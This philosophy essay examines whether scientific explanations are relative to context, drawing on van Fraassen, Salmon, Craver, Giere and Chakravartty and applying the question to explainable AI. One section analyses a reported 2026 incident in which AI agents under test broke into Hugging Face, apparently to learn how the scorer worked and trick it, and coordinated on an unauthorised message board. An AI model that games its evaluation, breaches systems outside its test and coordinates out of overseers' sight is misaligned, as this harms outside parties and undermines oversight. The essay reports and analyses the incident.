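# Perspectivism about scientific explanation, and whether explanations of AI systems are always relative to a chosen context

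## What perspectivism claims and what counts as an explanation

Perspectivism is the view in the philosophy of science that scientists always gain knowledge, including explanations, from some standpoint. A standpoint includes their background knowledge, instruments and concepts, and their interest in some questions more than others. The position took its present form only in this century and has no agreed definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* lists Kant, Nietzsche, the American pragmatists and Thomas Kuhn among its influences. People now ask a similar question about artificial intelligence, namely whether an explanation of a system's output holds for everyone or only relative to a context that someone has chosen.

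In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) discusses Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a fatal road accident. A carriage-builder attributes the death to a defect in the brake blocks, and a town planner attributes it to the tall shrubs at the turning. Both can be right, and they could agree on everything that happened that day. Van Fraassen says they differ in what they hold fixed. The planner holds the vehicle fixed and considers a different road. With a clear view, the accident need not have happened, even with the defective brakes. The carriage-builder holds the road fixed and considers a different vehicle. Since each varies what the other holds fixed, van Fraassen concludes that in a certain sense nobody can combine the two answers. An inquest could still record both, but no single hypothetical case can both vary the brakes and hold them fixed.

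Hanson's list also includes a physician, who cites multiple haemorrhage, and a barrister, who cites the driver's negligence. The physician differs from the carriage-builder even in what he explains, which is the death of a human organism rather than a crash.

The *explanandum* is what is to be explained, and the *explanans* is what explains it. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim used these terms in 1948 to set out the model from which the modern debate starts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts. In their model both consist of sentences, and the explanans must be true, entail the explanandum, and include at least one law of nature without which the derivation would fail. For example, Newton's laws, together with the masses of Mars and the sun and the planet's present position and velocity, entail where Mars will be at a later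 date, and so explain it. The demand for a law excludes accidental truths. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" helps explain why a particular sample expanded, but "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", even if true, does not explain why any one member is bald.

The two terms have outlived the model, and philosophers now apply them to events and facts as well as to sentences. Every later theory has also kept the distinction between describing something accurately and explaining it. A field guide may describe a species of bird correctly in every detail without explaining how the species came to look or behave as it does.

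### Facts in the world or answers to someone

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation needs anybody to give or receive it. Wesley Salmon, in *Scientific Explanation*, defended the ontic conception, which holds that explanations are themselves part of the world. He later wrote that explanations of nonhuman facts "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, supports this view by comparing two sentences. In one, a lecturer named Jon explains the action potential, the electrical pulse with which nerve cells signal. In the other, the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains it. Jon needs an audience, but the sentence about the ions could be true even if no creature had ever known it.

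Craver then imagines Jon telling his students that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse. The students follow the lecture and repeat it in the exam. Jon has explained something to them in the everyday sense, but his explanation is false because of what the ions do. Craver grants that people with limited minds and practical aims make lectures, diagrams and models, but he treats those matters as "downstream" from the question of what explains what.

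On the opposing view, an explanation is an answer, which van Fraassen describes as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context. *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (Bokulich 2016) also revises the account of the explanandum, arguing that scientists first explain a particular representation of a phenomenon, set within a research programme, and explain the phenomenon itself only through that representation. *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018) raises the related difficulty that people judge explanations as good or bad, but physical things such as ion flows do not aim to be good explanations. Craver can reply that people are judging Jon's lecture, and that the ions are the standard they judge it by.

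This dispute is partly about how to use the word "explanation". Nobody denies that audiences differ in what they understand. A derivation from general relativity may show a physicist, but not a layperson, why starlight bends near the sun, and Hempel and Salmon both accepted such differences. Van Fraassen lets context select which factors explain, but only from those that science already counts as relevant. The remaining disagreement is over whether any relation that deserves to be called explanation is left once everything about the questioner is set aside.

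### Realism, instrumentalism and the middle position

Perspectivists stake out their position between two older ones. Scientific realism, in the version of Stathis Psillos that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, has three commitments:

- There is a world independent of our minds and theories.
- We can have justified true beliefs about that world.
- Scientific terms refer to things in it.

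Not every realist accepts the last of these as stated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, most realists tie their view to successful reference and some do not, but they share a literal reading of scientific claims, including claims about things too small to see.

Instrumentalists treat a theory as a tool for predicting what we can observe. In its strict traditional form, instrumentalism holds that statements about unobservable things have no literal meaning, but many philosophers now use the label more loosely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, Cardinal Bellarmine accepted Copernicus's system as a useful instrument that fitted the appearances, whereas Galileo held that the planets really do orbit the sun.

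Realists argue mainly that the accurate predictions of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories were far from the truth. There are two problems with this argument. Scientists have abandoned many theories that once counted as successful, and what counts as success has changed. Successful models in use today also sometimes contradict one another about the same object. Perspectivists hope to take both problems seriously while still holding that there is a world that science is about. Ronald Giere, who brought the visual metaphor into contemporary philosophy of science, pointed out that what a person sees depends on both the surroundings and the eye, and argued that instruments and models are selective in the same way. According to Michela Massimi, knowledge may depend on the standpoint of a historical period or of a scientific culture, by which she means a field such as ecosystem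 ecology or classical field theory.

Critics doubt that perspectivism is a distinct position between realism and instrumentalism. Anjan Chakravartty argues that the defensible part of perspectivism is ordinary realism, while Margaret Morrison argues that perspectivism is instrumentalism under a new name. Which objection is stronger depends on what the perspectivist thinks a perspective limits.

*Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation* (Chakravartty 2010) begins with an uncontroversial sense of "perspective". The Mercator map shows the shapes of land masses fairly well but their relative sizes badly, and the Peters map does the reverse. Each gives a perspective on the earth, but we can still say which is better for shape and which for size, because land masses have shapes and areas independently of any map. A realist can readily accept that all inquiry starts from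 some perspective in this sense.

The controversy begins with the claim that perspectival facts are all we can know. By a perspectival fact Chakravartty means a proposition that is true only from, within or relative to a given perspective; a non-perspectival fact is true across perspectives. He finds two claims that a perspectivist might be making:

- We know only perspectival facts because non-perspectival facts are beyond our reach.
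- We know only perspectival facts because there are no others.

The weaker claim is about what we can know. It allows that the world exists independently of us, as realists hold, but casts doubt on their confidence that we can know it. The stronger claim, that there are no facts other than perspectival ones, is about the world itself. It has the odd consequence that someone confined to perspectives is not missing anything. Chakravartty rejects both claims. He reports that some passages in Giere and in Paul Teller, another perspectivist, could suggest the stronger claim, but that both men told him in correspondence that they prefer something like the weaker one. Giere wrote that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective", and it is hard to tell from that sentence alone which claim he meant.

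### Four things that may depend on context

Calling an explanation relative may therefore be a mild claim or a drastic one, depending on what varies with context. Four things could vary, and the road accident can illustrate each of them.

| What may depend on context | What that would mean for the accident |
|---|---|
| The question asked | The physician says why a person died; the carriage-builder says why a vehicle crashed. |
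| The features and vocabulary used | One account mentions brake blocks, another shrubs and sight lines. |
| The standards of acceptance | A court and a workshop may want different evidence before they accept that the brakes were at fault. |
| Truth itself | The brakes are defective relative to one standpoint and sound relative to another, and there is no further fact about them. |

The list is a working test applied to each of the eight cases that follow. None of the philosophers named above presents it in this form.

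Variation in one row need not bring variation in the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a realist can accept that social pressures may decide which research receives money and which methods scientists use. The conflict with realism starts if different pressures would have led scientists to accept results that contradict the present ones, and there is no standard outside those pressures by which to judge which results were right. Some sociologists of science, in what they call the Strong Programme, go this far and treat truth itself as relative to context. Hanson's example gives no reason to follow them, because his four witnesses can all be right about the same brakes, shrubs, driver and wounds.

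The distinction between standards and truth is the hardest to maintain, because scientists can compare a theory with the world only through tests, and a community decides which tests count. A realist says that a claim can pass every test of its day and still be false. Someone who cannot make sense of truth apart from the tests will conclude that what is true changes when the standards change.

### Explaining a machine-learning model

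A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights or parameters. People choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Given enough labelled photographs, training can produce a model that tells cats from dogs without any code describing ears or whiskers. A neural network is one type of model, made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Large networks have billions of weights.

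Anyone who has the weights and the input can repeat the calculation step by step on a computer. The output follows deductively from the list of multiplications and additions. But a reader would not learn from the list whether the model relied on the animal or on the sofa behind it, what change to the photograph would have altered the result, or whether the model will fail on pictures taken at night. On the ontic conception, the calculation, or the process in the machine that carries it out, already explains the output, and people only have to describe it. Someone who thinks of explanations as answers to questions would say that the list is only material for an explanation, and that no explanation exists until somebody has asked one of these questions.

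Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to supply what the list of sums leaves out. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) includes a definition that gives the field two tasks, building transparent models and generating explanations for "black box" models, whose workings people cannot follow. Under another definition in the survey, explanations should help users trust a system as much as it deserves. A method might serve the aims of one definition well and those of the other badly.

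Explanation methods differ too. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) covers several that explain a single output. Feature attribution divides the output among the model's input variables. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have led to a different output. Probing tests what information a network's internal activity carries. Some of these methods need access to the model's internals, while others need only its inputs and outputs. Access to internals does not guarantee a more useful explanation. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations of internal mechanisms are often unsuitable for non-experts.

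Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), like philosophers, disagree about what an explanation is. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for XAI methods, treats an explanation as both a process and a product, shaped partly by the recipient's beliefs and background knowledge. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) classifies methods by their underlying assumptions about what explanations are. It places layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives each pixel of an image a score for its part in the output, among the methods based on the assumption that explanations exist only in the human mind. This classification is open to doubt, because once the rule for calculating the scores is fixed, they are the same for every viewer. The scores do depend on a designer's earlier choice of that rule or, in the related deep Taylor method, of the reference point around which the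 calculation approximates the model.

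## The tower and its shadow: explanations as answers to chosen questions

A flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. The pole, the shadow and the ray of light form a right-angled triangle, so we can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, here about 53 degrees. We can also use the triangle to calculate the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Both calculations fit Hempel and Oppenheim's model, since each derives a truth from a law and some particular facts. Yet only the first seems to explain its result, because the length of the shadow isn't why the pole is 100 feet high. Philosophers call this the asymmetry of explanation, and many of them take it as a sign that explanation follows an order in the world, such as the order of cause and effect.

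Van Fraassen answers with a short story. A traveller having tea on the terrace of a French country house complains when the shadow of a tower creeps towards his chair. His host, the Chevalier, says that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. The queen would have been 175 years old that year, so he made the tower 175 feet high, and the height determines the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the traveller that the tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so in her account the shadow explains why the tower is as tall as it is.

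Van Fraassen reasons that if asymmetries come from questioners' interests, a change of context should sometimes reverse them, and he offers the story as a case where it does. But the Chevalier's wish for the shadow, which came before the tower, made him build it to that height, not the shadow itself. Van Fraassen grants this, describing the change as a switch from one sort of efficient cause to another, namely a person's desires. So the story supports only the conclusion that a shadow can help explain the height of something that somebody built to cast it, which a hill is not.

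The Chevalier and the maid also contradict each other. They give different reasons for his choice of the tower's height, and unless he had both reasons, one of them is wrong.

### The three parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen's theory starts from the claim that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. He identifies the question with three things, written Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- P, the topic, is the proposition that the questioner wants explained.
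- X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives that includes P.
- R, the relevance relation, is the kind of connection that something must have to P and X to count as a reason.

One of his examples is a metal conductor that warps during a short circuit in a power station. Someone who asks why it warped may want to know what events led to it, such as someone closing a switch by mistake. An engineer who already knows those events may want to know the standing conditions that let them warp the conductor, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. A third person may want to know, perhaps out of a misunderstanding, what function the warping serves in running the station. All three ask about the same topic in the same words, but R differs. Similarly, "Why does the blood circulate?" can be answered by saying that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues.

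People seldom state X or R when they ask a question, so the listener must infer them from the context. Suppose a father asks why the porch light is on, and his son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is impudent if the father wanted a reason such as that guests are coming, but it is just what he needs if the two of them are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

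A direct answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X, because A". The speaker claims that P is true, that all the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to P and X. Van Fraassen insists that the word "because" adds only the last of these claims and does not commit the speaker to necessary connections in nature. If someone asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me", provided the question was about the events leading up to it. If the question was about his motive, he would have to say that he had no real reason and got up out of habit.

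A why-question can also be out of place. It presupposes that P is true, that nothing else in X is true, and that at least one proposition of the kind R requires is true. The question arises only if K, the theories and information that the people talking accept, implies the first two presuppositions and does not rule out the third. So one group may be right to reject a question that arises for another.

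Two consequences of this theory distinguish it from the ontic conception that Salmon and Craver defend. First, van Fraassen denies that an all-knowing being would possess the complete explanation of an event. Such a being would have the information to answer any question, but if it had no particular interests, no why-question would arise for it, and the information alone would not be an explanation. Second, he denies that explaining requires a true theory. We say that Newton explained the tides, although we no longer think his theory is correct. Hempel and Oppenheim required the explanans to be true, so they would have had to say that Newton only seemed to explain the tides.

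### Why Adam ate the apple

Van Fraassen takes the standard illustration of contrast from unpublished work by Bengt Hansson. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the last question but not the second, since a pear would also have satisfied his hunger. An answer to the second could be that Eve offered him an apple.

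The contrast in a question can also determine whether it has an answer. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and few of them do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, a doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis. Suppose she asks instead why he has it when the other members of his country club, who all have untreated syphilis too, do not. The doctor then has no answer, even though the medical facts about the son are the same.

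Some philosophers think that contrasts are dispensable and that "Why P rather than Q?" combines two plain questions, "Why P?" and "Why not Q?". Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues against this with an example from Peter Lipton, who went to see the play *Jumpers*. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out. John Carroll had replied that the preference explains both. Gijsbers then imagines a man who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. He too prefers contemporary plays, but citing that preference would be bizarre if someone wondered why he was in a theatre at all. Gijsbers argues that the contrast lets the person answering take something for granted, in this case that the man was going to one of the two plays.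 Hanson's town planner took the vehicle for granted in the same way.

Gijsbers also finds that "rather than" is used to ask two kinds of question. Adam could not both eat the apple and hand it back untouched, so one answer deals with both possibilities. Smith and Jones, however, could both have had paresis, so a full answer to why Smith rather than Jones got it applies the same generalisation twice, to Smith, who had untreated syphilis, and to Jones, who did not. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels. Van Fraassen's definition does not separate the two cases, because it requires only that the other members of X be false, and "Jones got paresis" is false.

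### How one answer beats another

People who agree on the question may still disagree about which answer is best. Van Fraassen proposes three tests, though he says he is less confident in this part of his theory than in the rest.

First, how probable is A, given K, which is what the people talking accept? If K implies that A is false, the answer fails. Second, how far does A favour P over the other members of X? Everyone already knows that P happened, so this has to be measured without that knowledge, using only the part of K made up of general theory and some other facts. An answer scores highest if A, together with this part of K, implies P and excludes the alternatives. Otherwise it should shift probability towards P. An answer can favour P over the alternatives even while making P slightly less probable. In van Fraassen's example with a thousand alternatives, P has a probability of 0.099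 before the answer, and nine others are just as probable. Afterwards P has a probability of 0.090, but each of the other 999 has a probability of about 0.001.

The third test compares A with other possible answers. At one university, women had a lower admission rate than men, so "Janet is a woman" seemed to help explain why Janet was not admitted. But within each department the rates were about the same, and women had tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to the probability of her rejection. Statisticians say that the department screens off her sex, and this makes the department the better answer.

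Van Fraassen offers no formula for combining the three tests and doubts one would be worth having. He concedes that he can say little about which part of K belongs in the second test, so he leaves that to context as well.

### Whether any truth can explain any other

The best-known objection concerns R. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), Kitcher and Salmon argue that the theory lets almost anything explain almost anything. The definitions yield this result for any two truths, such as P, "the conductor warped", and A, "Mars has two moons". Let X contain P and its negation, and let R be the relation that holds only between A and the pair ⟨P, X⟩. R qualifies because a relation in logic may be just a list of the things it relates. The answer "The conductor warped rather than not, because Mars has two moons" is then correct, because P is true, its negation is false, A is true, and A bears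 R to the pair. It is also the only direct answer, because nothing else bears R to the pair.

Nobody would ask that question, but Kitcher and Salmon give an example of one that people might ask. Why did John F. Kennedy die on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day of that year, where R is astral influence? An astrologer answers with a true description of the positions of the stars and planets. The tests for ranking answers do not reliably exclude such a reply. If it gives the planets' positions at the moment of Kennedy's death, astronomers can calculate the date from them, so the reply implies the topic and excludes every other day of the year. It therefore favours the topic as strongly as any answer could, as the flagpole's shadow would if somebody offered it to explain the pole's height.

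Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, draw on a reply by Alan Richardson to defend van Fraassen. They point out that van Fraassen wrote, before setting out the triple, that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Applied to R, this limit excludes astral influence, because astrology is not accepted science. Van Fraassen would therefore reject the question about Kennedy without ranking its answers. Lloyd and Anderson are right about what van Fraassen wrote, but he did not build the limit into his formal definition, and critics still overlook it. Wayne, in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, attributes to him a theory with no restrictions on R.

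Kitcher and Salmon anticipated a problem with this limit. If van Fraassen adds constraints strong enough that not just anything can explain anything, they argue, he must admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, which he wants to avoid as an empiricist. Lloyd and Anderson answer that "objectively relevant" need only mean "listed as relevant by the theories we accept", since nobody has any other way to find out which relations are objective. In their example, Jane accepts a biomedical theory that links smoking to lung cancer, and she explains that one man in a study developed the disease because he smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick is convinced that smoking is irrelevant. He may reject the question if he is justified in holding a rival scientific theory, but if his conviction comes from a tarot reader, he can only admit that he does not know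 the answer.

Realists will ask about people whose accepted science included astrology. On Lloyd and Anderson's account, such people had no grounds for refusing astrological questions and could answer them. Salmon would add that their answers were wrong because the planets never had that influence. Lloyd and Anderson do not try to refute him, and claim only that his extra standard makes no difference to how anyone accepts, gives or judges explanations. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether relevance itself changes when accepted science does, or only our opinion of what is relevant. Their defence therefore answers the charge that van Fraassen lets anything count as an explanation, but it leaves the hardest part of the problem to the sciences, because *The Pragmatics of Explanation* does not say what makes a factor scientifically relevant.

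### Context, standards and truth

"I am happy" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, because "I" refers to a different person each time. This doesn't make happiness relative. Van Fraassen treats context the same way: it determines which proposition a sentence expresses, and the world then determines whether that proposition is true. For why-questions, context supplies X and R, and once they are fixed, the truth of an answer no longer varies with the speaker. Of the four things that may depend on context, the tower and apple examples show variation in the question but don't require variation in truth.

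Carroll (2020), in *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?*, thinks even this gives context too large a role. He rejects two theses that he attributes to van Fraassen, James Woodward and others. According to the Relevance Thesis, the truth of an explanation sentence depends on which factors are relevant in the context; according to the Contrastivity Thesis, it depends on a contrast that the context supplies. If both are mistaken, "Adam ate the apple because he was hungry" does not become false when the conversation turns to pears, and a speaker can give an explanation that is true but no use to the person asking. This fits the porch light example well, since the son's impudent reply was true, but it fits the country club example less well. The mother asks what sets her son apart from the other club members, who also have syphilis. Telling her that he has paresis because of his syphilis seems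 to be a mistake about what the syphilis explains.

According to Wayne, Woodward gives context a narrow role. Our interests determine which question we ask, but a fully specified question has only one correct explanation. Wayne wants to give context a larger role without allowing astrology to count as explanation. He holds that scientists who share the same theory and models may legitimately apply different standards of explanation, because their disciplines prioritize different goals, such as prediction, intervention or understanding. He calls this constrained contextualism.

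One of his cases is Archimedes' principle, which states that the upward force on a body in a fluid equals the weight W of the fluid it displaces. Hydrodynamics derives this from the pressure difference between the body's lower and upper surfaces. In that derivation, W is just the product of the displaced fluid's density, its volume and the acceleration due to gravity. A second derivation starts from conservation of energy. When a body of weight w rises by a distance h, its potential energy grows by wh, while the fluid that takes its place sinks and loses Wh. The net upward force is therefore W − w, and W enters the argument as a single quantity. The philosopher Marc Lange holds that, given the second derivation, physicists may cite W as an explanation wherever they use the principle. Wayne replies that theory alone is not enough to determine which explanations succeed here, and that the goals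 of the discipline play an essential part.

If Wayne is right, both the question and the standards for accepting an answer vary. A follower of Woodward could reply that the two derivations answer different questions, one about how the fluid pushes on the body and the other about why the force must equal a weight. With enough ingenuity, one can redescribe almost any difference in standards as a difference in R, so Wayne's position is most convincing where two communities agree on the whole triple and still disagree about whether an answer is good enough.

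*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) defines the listener's role precisely and removes the freedom to choose any R. It agrees with Kitcher and Salmon that van Fraassen leaves relevance unanalysed. It assumes that "why" and "because" convey relations of dependence, usually causal ones, and derives the rest of the account from how people cooperate in conversation. In the paper's example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she has just been in Rome. Let A be her being in Rome, B sunshine there and C a visit to a tanning salon, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false. She is tanned if C is true, or if A and B both are, so her tan has the value max(C, min(A, B)). To work out what would have happened if she had stayed at home, one sets A to 0, leaves B and C as they were and recalculates.

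The value of Alice's answer depends on what Bob already knows, although the formula is the same for every listener. If Bob did not know about the trip, he can infer that Rome was sunny and that she spent time outdoors. If he already knew about it, or knows that it rained in Rome all week, he will still be puzzled. The causal assumption also excludes Salmon's example of the man who avoids pregnancy by taking his wife's birth control pills. Learning about the pills might make his failure to become pregnant less surprising, but the pills did not cause it. Harding and colleagues claim that several recognised explanatory virtues emerge from this combination of causal dependence and conversation, without being written into the theory. On their account, the listener's knowledge affects which true statement about causes is worth making, but not what the causes are.

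### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents are programs built on a language model that carry out a task in many steps. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand the workings of the test's scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has succeeded.

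In van Fraassen's terms, the topic P is that the agents attacked Hugging Face, the contrast class X adds the possibility that they kept to the test they had been given, and the relevance relation R is motive. Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the findings, writes that the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. This is consistent with the first statement, since knowing how the scorer works would help an agent trick it. The claim that the agents mainly wanted to steal the test answers would conflict with the first statement. It has the same topic, contrast class and relevance relation, so no choice of perspective can make both right.

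An engineer who has to prevent a second attack asks instead why the agents reached Hugging Face rather than being stopped inside the test. R is now the set of conditions that made the attack possible, and a good answer names a failure in the safeguards. A third question is why so many agents acted together when each was supposed to work alone. Part of the answer is that they shared a message board that nobody had authorised. Both answers are compatible with the one about motive. The motive would not have led to the attack if the safeguards had held, but weak safeguards do not explain why the agents headed for the scorer. A company could truthfully mention only the safeguards, but it would leave out what the agents were after, just as it would leave out its own part in the attack if it mentioned only the motive.

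The question about motive also presupposes that the agents had motives. Someone who denies that a language model can want anything will say that the question does not arise, and may ask instead which outcomes the test rewarded. Van Fraassen would allow a speaker to use "motive" because it fits the agents' behaviour, without believing that real motives lie behind that behaviour.

Even those who accept the question still have to judge how likely the answer is to be true. The investigators had to reconstruct the motive after the event, and some of their evidence was unreliable. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

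According to the same article, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. We can ask why those 700 took part when the other 500 or so did not. This is a contrast of parallels, like the one between Smith and Jones, and the motive may not help explain it. If all 1,200 agents had the same interest in the scorer, the investigators are in the position of the doctor at the country club and would have to find something else that set the attackers apart.

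## Two brain scanners: how instruments and background knowledge select what is explained

Van Fraassen leaves it to the sciences to decide which factors may explain something. But scientists can cite only factors that they can detect or infer, and every instrument detects some things and misses others. Ronald Giere built his perspectivism on this fact, and in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) he uses two kinds of brain scanner as an example. Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the head and records how much the tissue absorbs, which shows the brain's structure. Positron emission tomography (PET) records gamma rays from a radioactive tracer in the patient's body and can show how active different parts of the brain are.

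A hypothetical patient wakes up unable to find the words for ordinary objects. A CT scan the next day shows a small dark patch in his left thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Dying tissue takes up water and absorbs fewer X-rays, so the radiologist concludes that an artery is blocked. The language areas of the cortex look normal. A few weeks later, a PET scan with a sugar-like tracer shows those language areas using much less sugar than the matching areas on the right.

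The CT scan supports the explanation that the patient can't find his words because a stroke destroyed part of his thalamus, while the PET scan supports the explanation that his language areas are underactive. The first doesn't explain why damage so far from the language areas should affect his speech, and the second doesn't explain why areas that look intact should be underactive. The likely link is that the language areas no longer receive signals from the thalamus, an effect neurologists call diaschisis.

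### Before anyone sees a picture

When Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a faint green glow on a coated screen in 1895, he needed about seven weeks to work out what he was looking at. He could not use the glow to learn about the rays from his tube until he had connected the two. Hospital staff rely on many connections of this kind, and engineers have built most of them into the scanner and its software.

Before a PET scan, someone has to choose a tracer. The usual choice is fluorodeoxyglucose, a form of glucose with a radioactive fluorine atom. Cells take it up like glucose but cannot fully process it, so it collects where they use the most glucose. A doctor who reads the image as a picture of brain activity assumes that more active nerve tissue uses more glucose. A different tracer attaches to amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. With it, the same machine would show protein deposits,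 and the man's underactive language areas might not stand out.

The scanner must also allow for gamma rays that never reach its detectors. When a tracer atom decays, it emits a positron, which meets a nearby electron, and the two turn into a pair of gamma rays travelling in almost opposite directions. If detectors on both sides of the head respond at almost the same moment, the scanner counts one decay somewhere on the line between them. But the head absorbs or deflects many of the rays. Let L be the length of the line inside the head, x the distance that one ray travels through tissue, and μ the rate of loss per centimetre. One ray escapes with probability e^(−μx) and its partner with probability e^(−μ(L−x)). The probability that both escape is the product, e^(−μL), which does not depend on x. Correcting for the lost rays therefore requires knowing the tissue along the line but not the atom's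 position, which the scan is meant to find.

For soft tissue, μ is about 0.096 per centimetre at this energy. About 18% of the pairs escape along an 18-centimetre line through the middle of the head, compared with about 56% along a 6-centimetre line near its edge. Without the correction, the thalamus would look far less active than it is on both the healthy and damaged sides.

In both CT and PET, a computer then has to turn totals along lines into an image. If each row and column of a two-by-two square adds up to 5, the tracer could be entirely in the top-left and bottom-right cells, entirely in the other two, or spread evenly over all four. A measurement along the diagonal from top left to bottom right would distinguish these arrangements, with totals of 10, 0 and 5 respectively. Real scanners measure along many lines, but the counts vary by chance, and many slightly different images fit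 them about equally well. The software needs a rule for choosing among these images. A rule that favours smooth images removes speckle but may also erase a small patch of damage.

None of this makes the images arbitrary. Technicians test scanners on phantoms, which are containers with known contents, and an image that doesn't match those contents is wrong whatever the operator was interested in.

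### From eyes to instruments to theories

Giere begins with colour vision. Most people have three types of colour receptor in the eye, each sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. To them, a mixture of red and green light can look the same yellow as light of a single wavelength, but an animal with different receptors might tell the two apart. Giere concludes that the colours we experience are a joint product of our surroundings and our visual system. Judgements about colour can be right or wrong, but only relative to a type of visual system.

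He finds the same two features in instruments. Each responds only to certain inputs, and its output depends partly on its own construction. One of the telescopes on the Compton Gamma Ray Observatory, for instance, detected only gamma rays with energies between 1 and 30 million electronvolts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the first stage of his argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

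1. Science rests on observation, and observation in contemporary science requires instruments.
2. Human vision responds only to a limited range of stimuli.
3. Every instrument also responds only to a limited range of stimuli.
4. Detection systems with different sensitivities give different perspectives on the same object.
5. So observation with instruments is perspectival in the same way as vision.

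In the second stage, Giere argues that theories are perspectival too, because they are models or sets of models, and people who build models also select only some features of the world.

The first stage depends on steps 3 and 4. Step 1 only determines how much of science the conclusion covers. The comparison with colour makes the conclusion easier to grasp, but Giere does not need it, since the limits of a CT scanner are plain whatever colours turn out to be. This helps him, because philosophers still disagree about whether colours depend on perceivers.

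The second stage depends on the claim that models are selective in the same way as instruments, but the likeness is weaker here. A CT scanner cannot register sugar use, whereas someone who models the man's stroke without the chemistry of glucose can usually add it later. Giere can correctly reply that no model will ever include everything, but neither stage has a premise about truth, and he needs an account of what models do to supply one.

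### Similarity in place of truth

Giere holds that "an agent represents features of the world for specific purposes". Almost any two things are alike in some way, so a model represents something only when a person uses it to pick out certain likenesses. The same image can serve several purposes. Astronomers have mapped the Milky Way using gamma rays of 1.8 million electronvolts, which come from the decay of a form of aluminium. One astronomer may use such a map to study the aluminium, and another to locate the massive stars that produced it.

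The user's purpose also determines how close the likeness must be. A surgeon planning to put a needle into the man's thalamus needs the CT image to match the brain to within a millimetre or two, but a doctor who wants to know which side the stroke was on needs much less precision. Giere holds that scientists may claim only that a model is similar enough to its target, in the relevant respects, for the purpose at hand. He thinks a model would have to fit the world perfectly in every respect to be true, and no model does. He allows that claims can be true within a perspective, and that people who share the perspective can agree on them.

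This doesn't replace truth as completely as it appears to. "The dark patch in the image lies within two millimetres of the dead tissue" is a claim about similarity, and it is either true or false. The surgeon's purpose explains why two millimetres matter but doesn't change the distance. Giere is right that an image or a set of equations isn't true or false in the way a sentence is, but it doesn't follow that the sentences people assert from the image are true only relative to their purposes.

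### Part of the truth

Chakravartty disputes the inference from limited detection to limited truth. He distinguishes two arguments that perspectivists may base on instruments. One is that detection is partial, because an instrument responds to only some features of a thing. The other is that detection is conditioned, because the instrument contributes to the result.

Chakravartty answers the first by pointing out that courts ask witnesses for the truth and also for the whole truth. The second demand would be redundant if leaving something out made a statement untrue. Someone can describe the front of a house correctly without mentioning the back. Similarly, physicists can learn that charged bodies exert forces on one another by using detectors that respond to little besides charge and motion. Chakravartty quotes Peter Lipton's remark that "completeness and objectivity are orthogonal", meaning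 that a description can have one without the other. This reply is convincing. The man's CT scan doesn't show how his brain uses sugar, but it correctly shows a dead patch in his thalamus.

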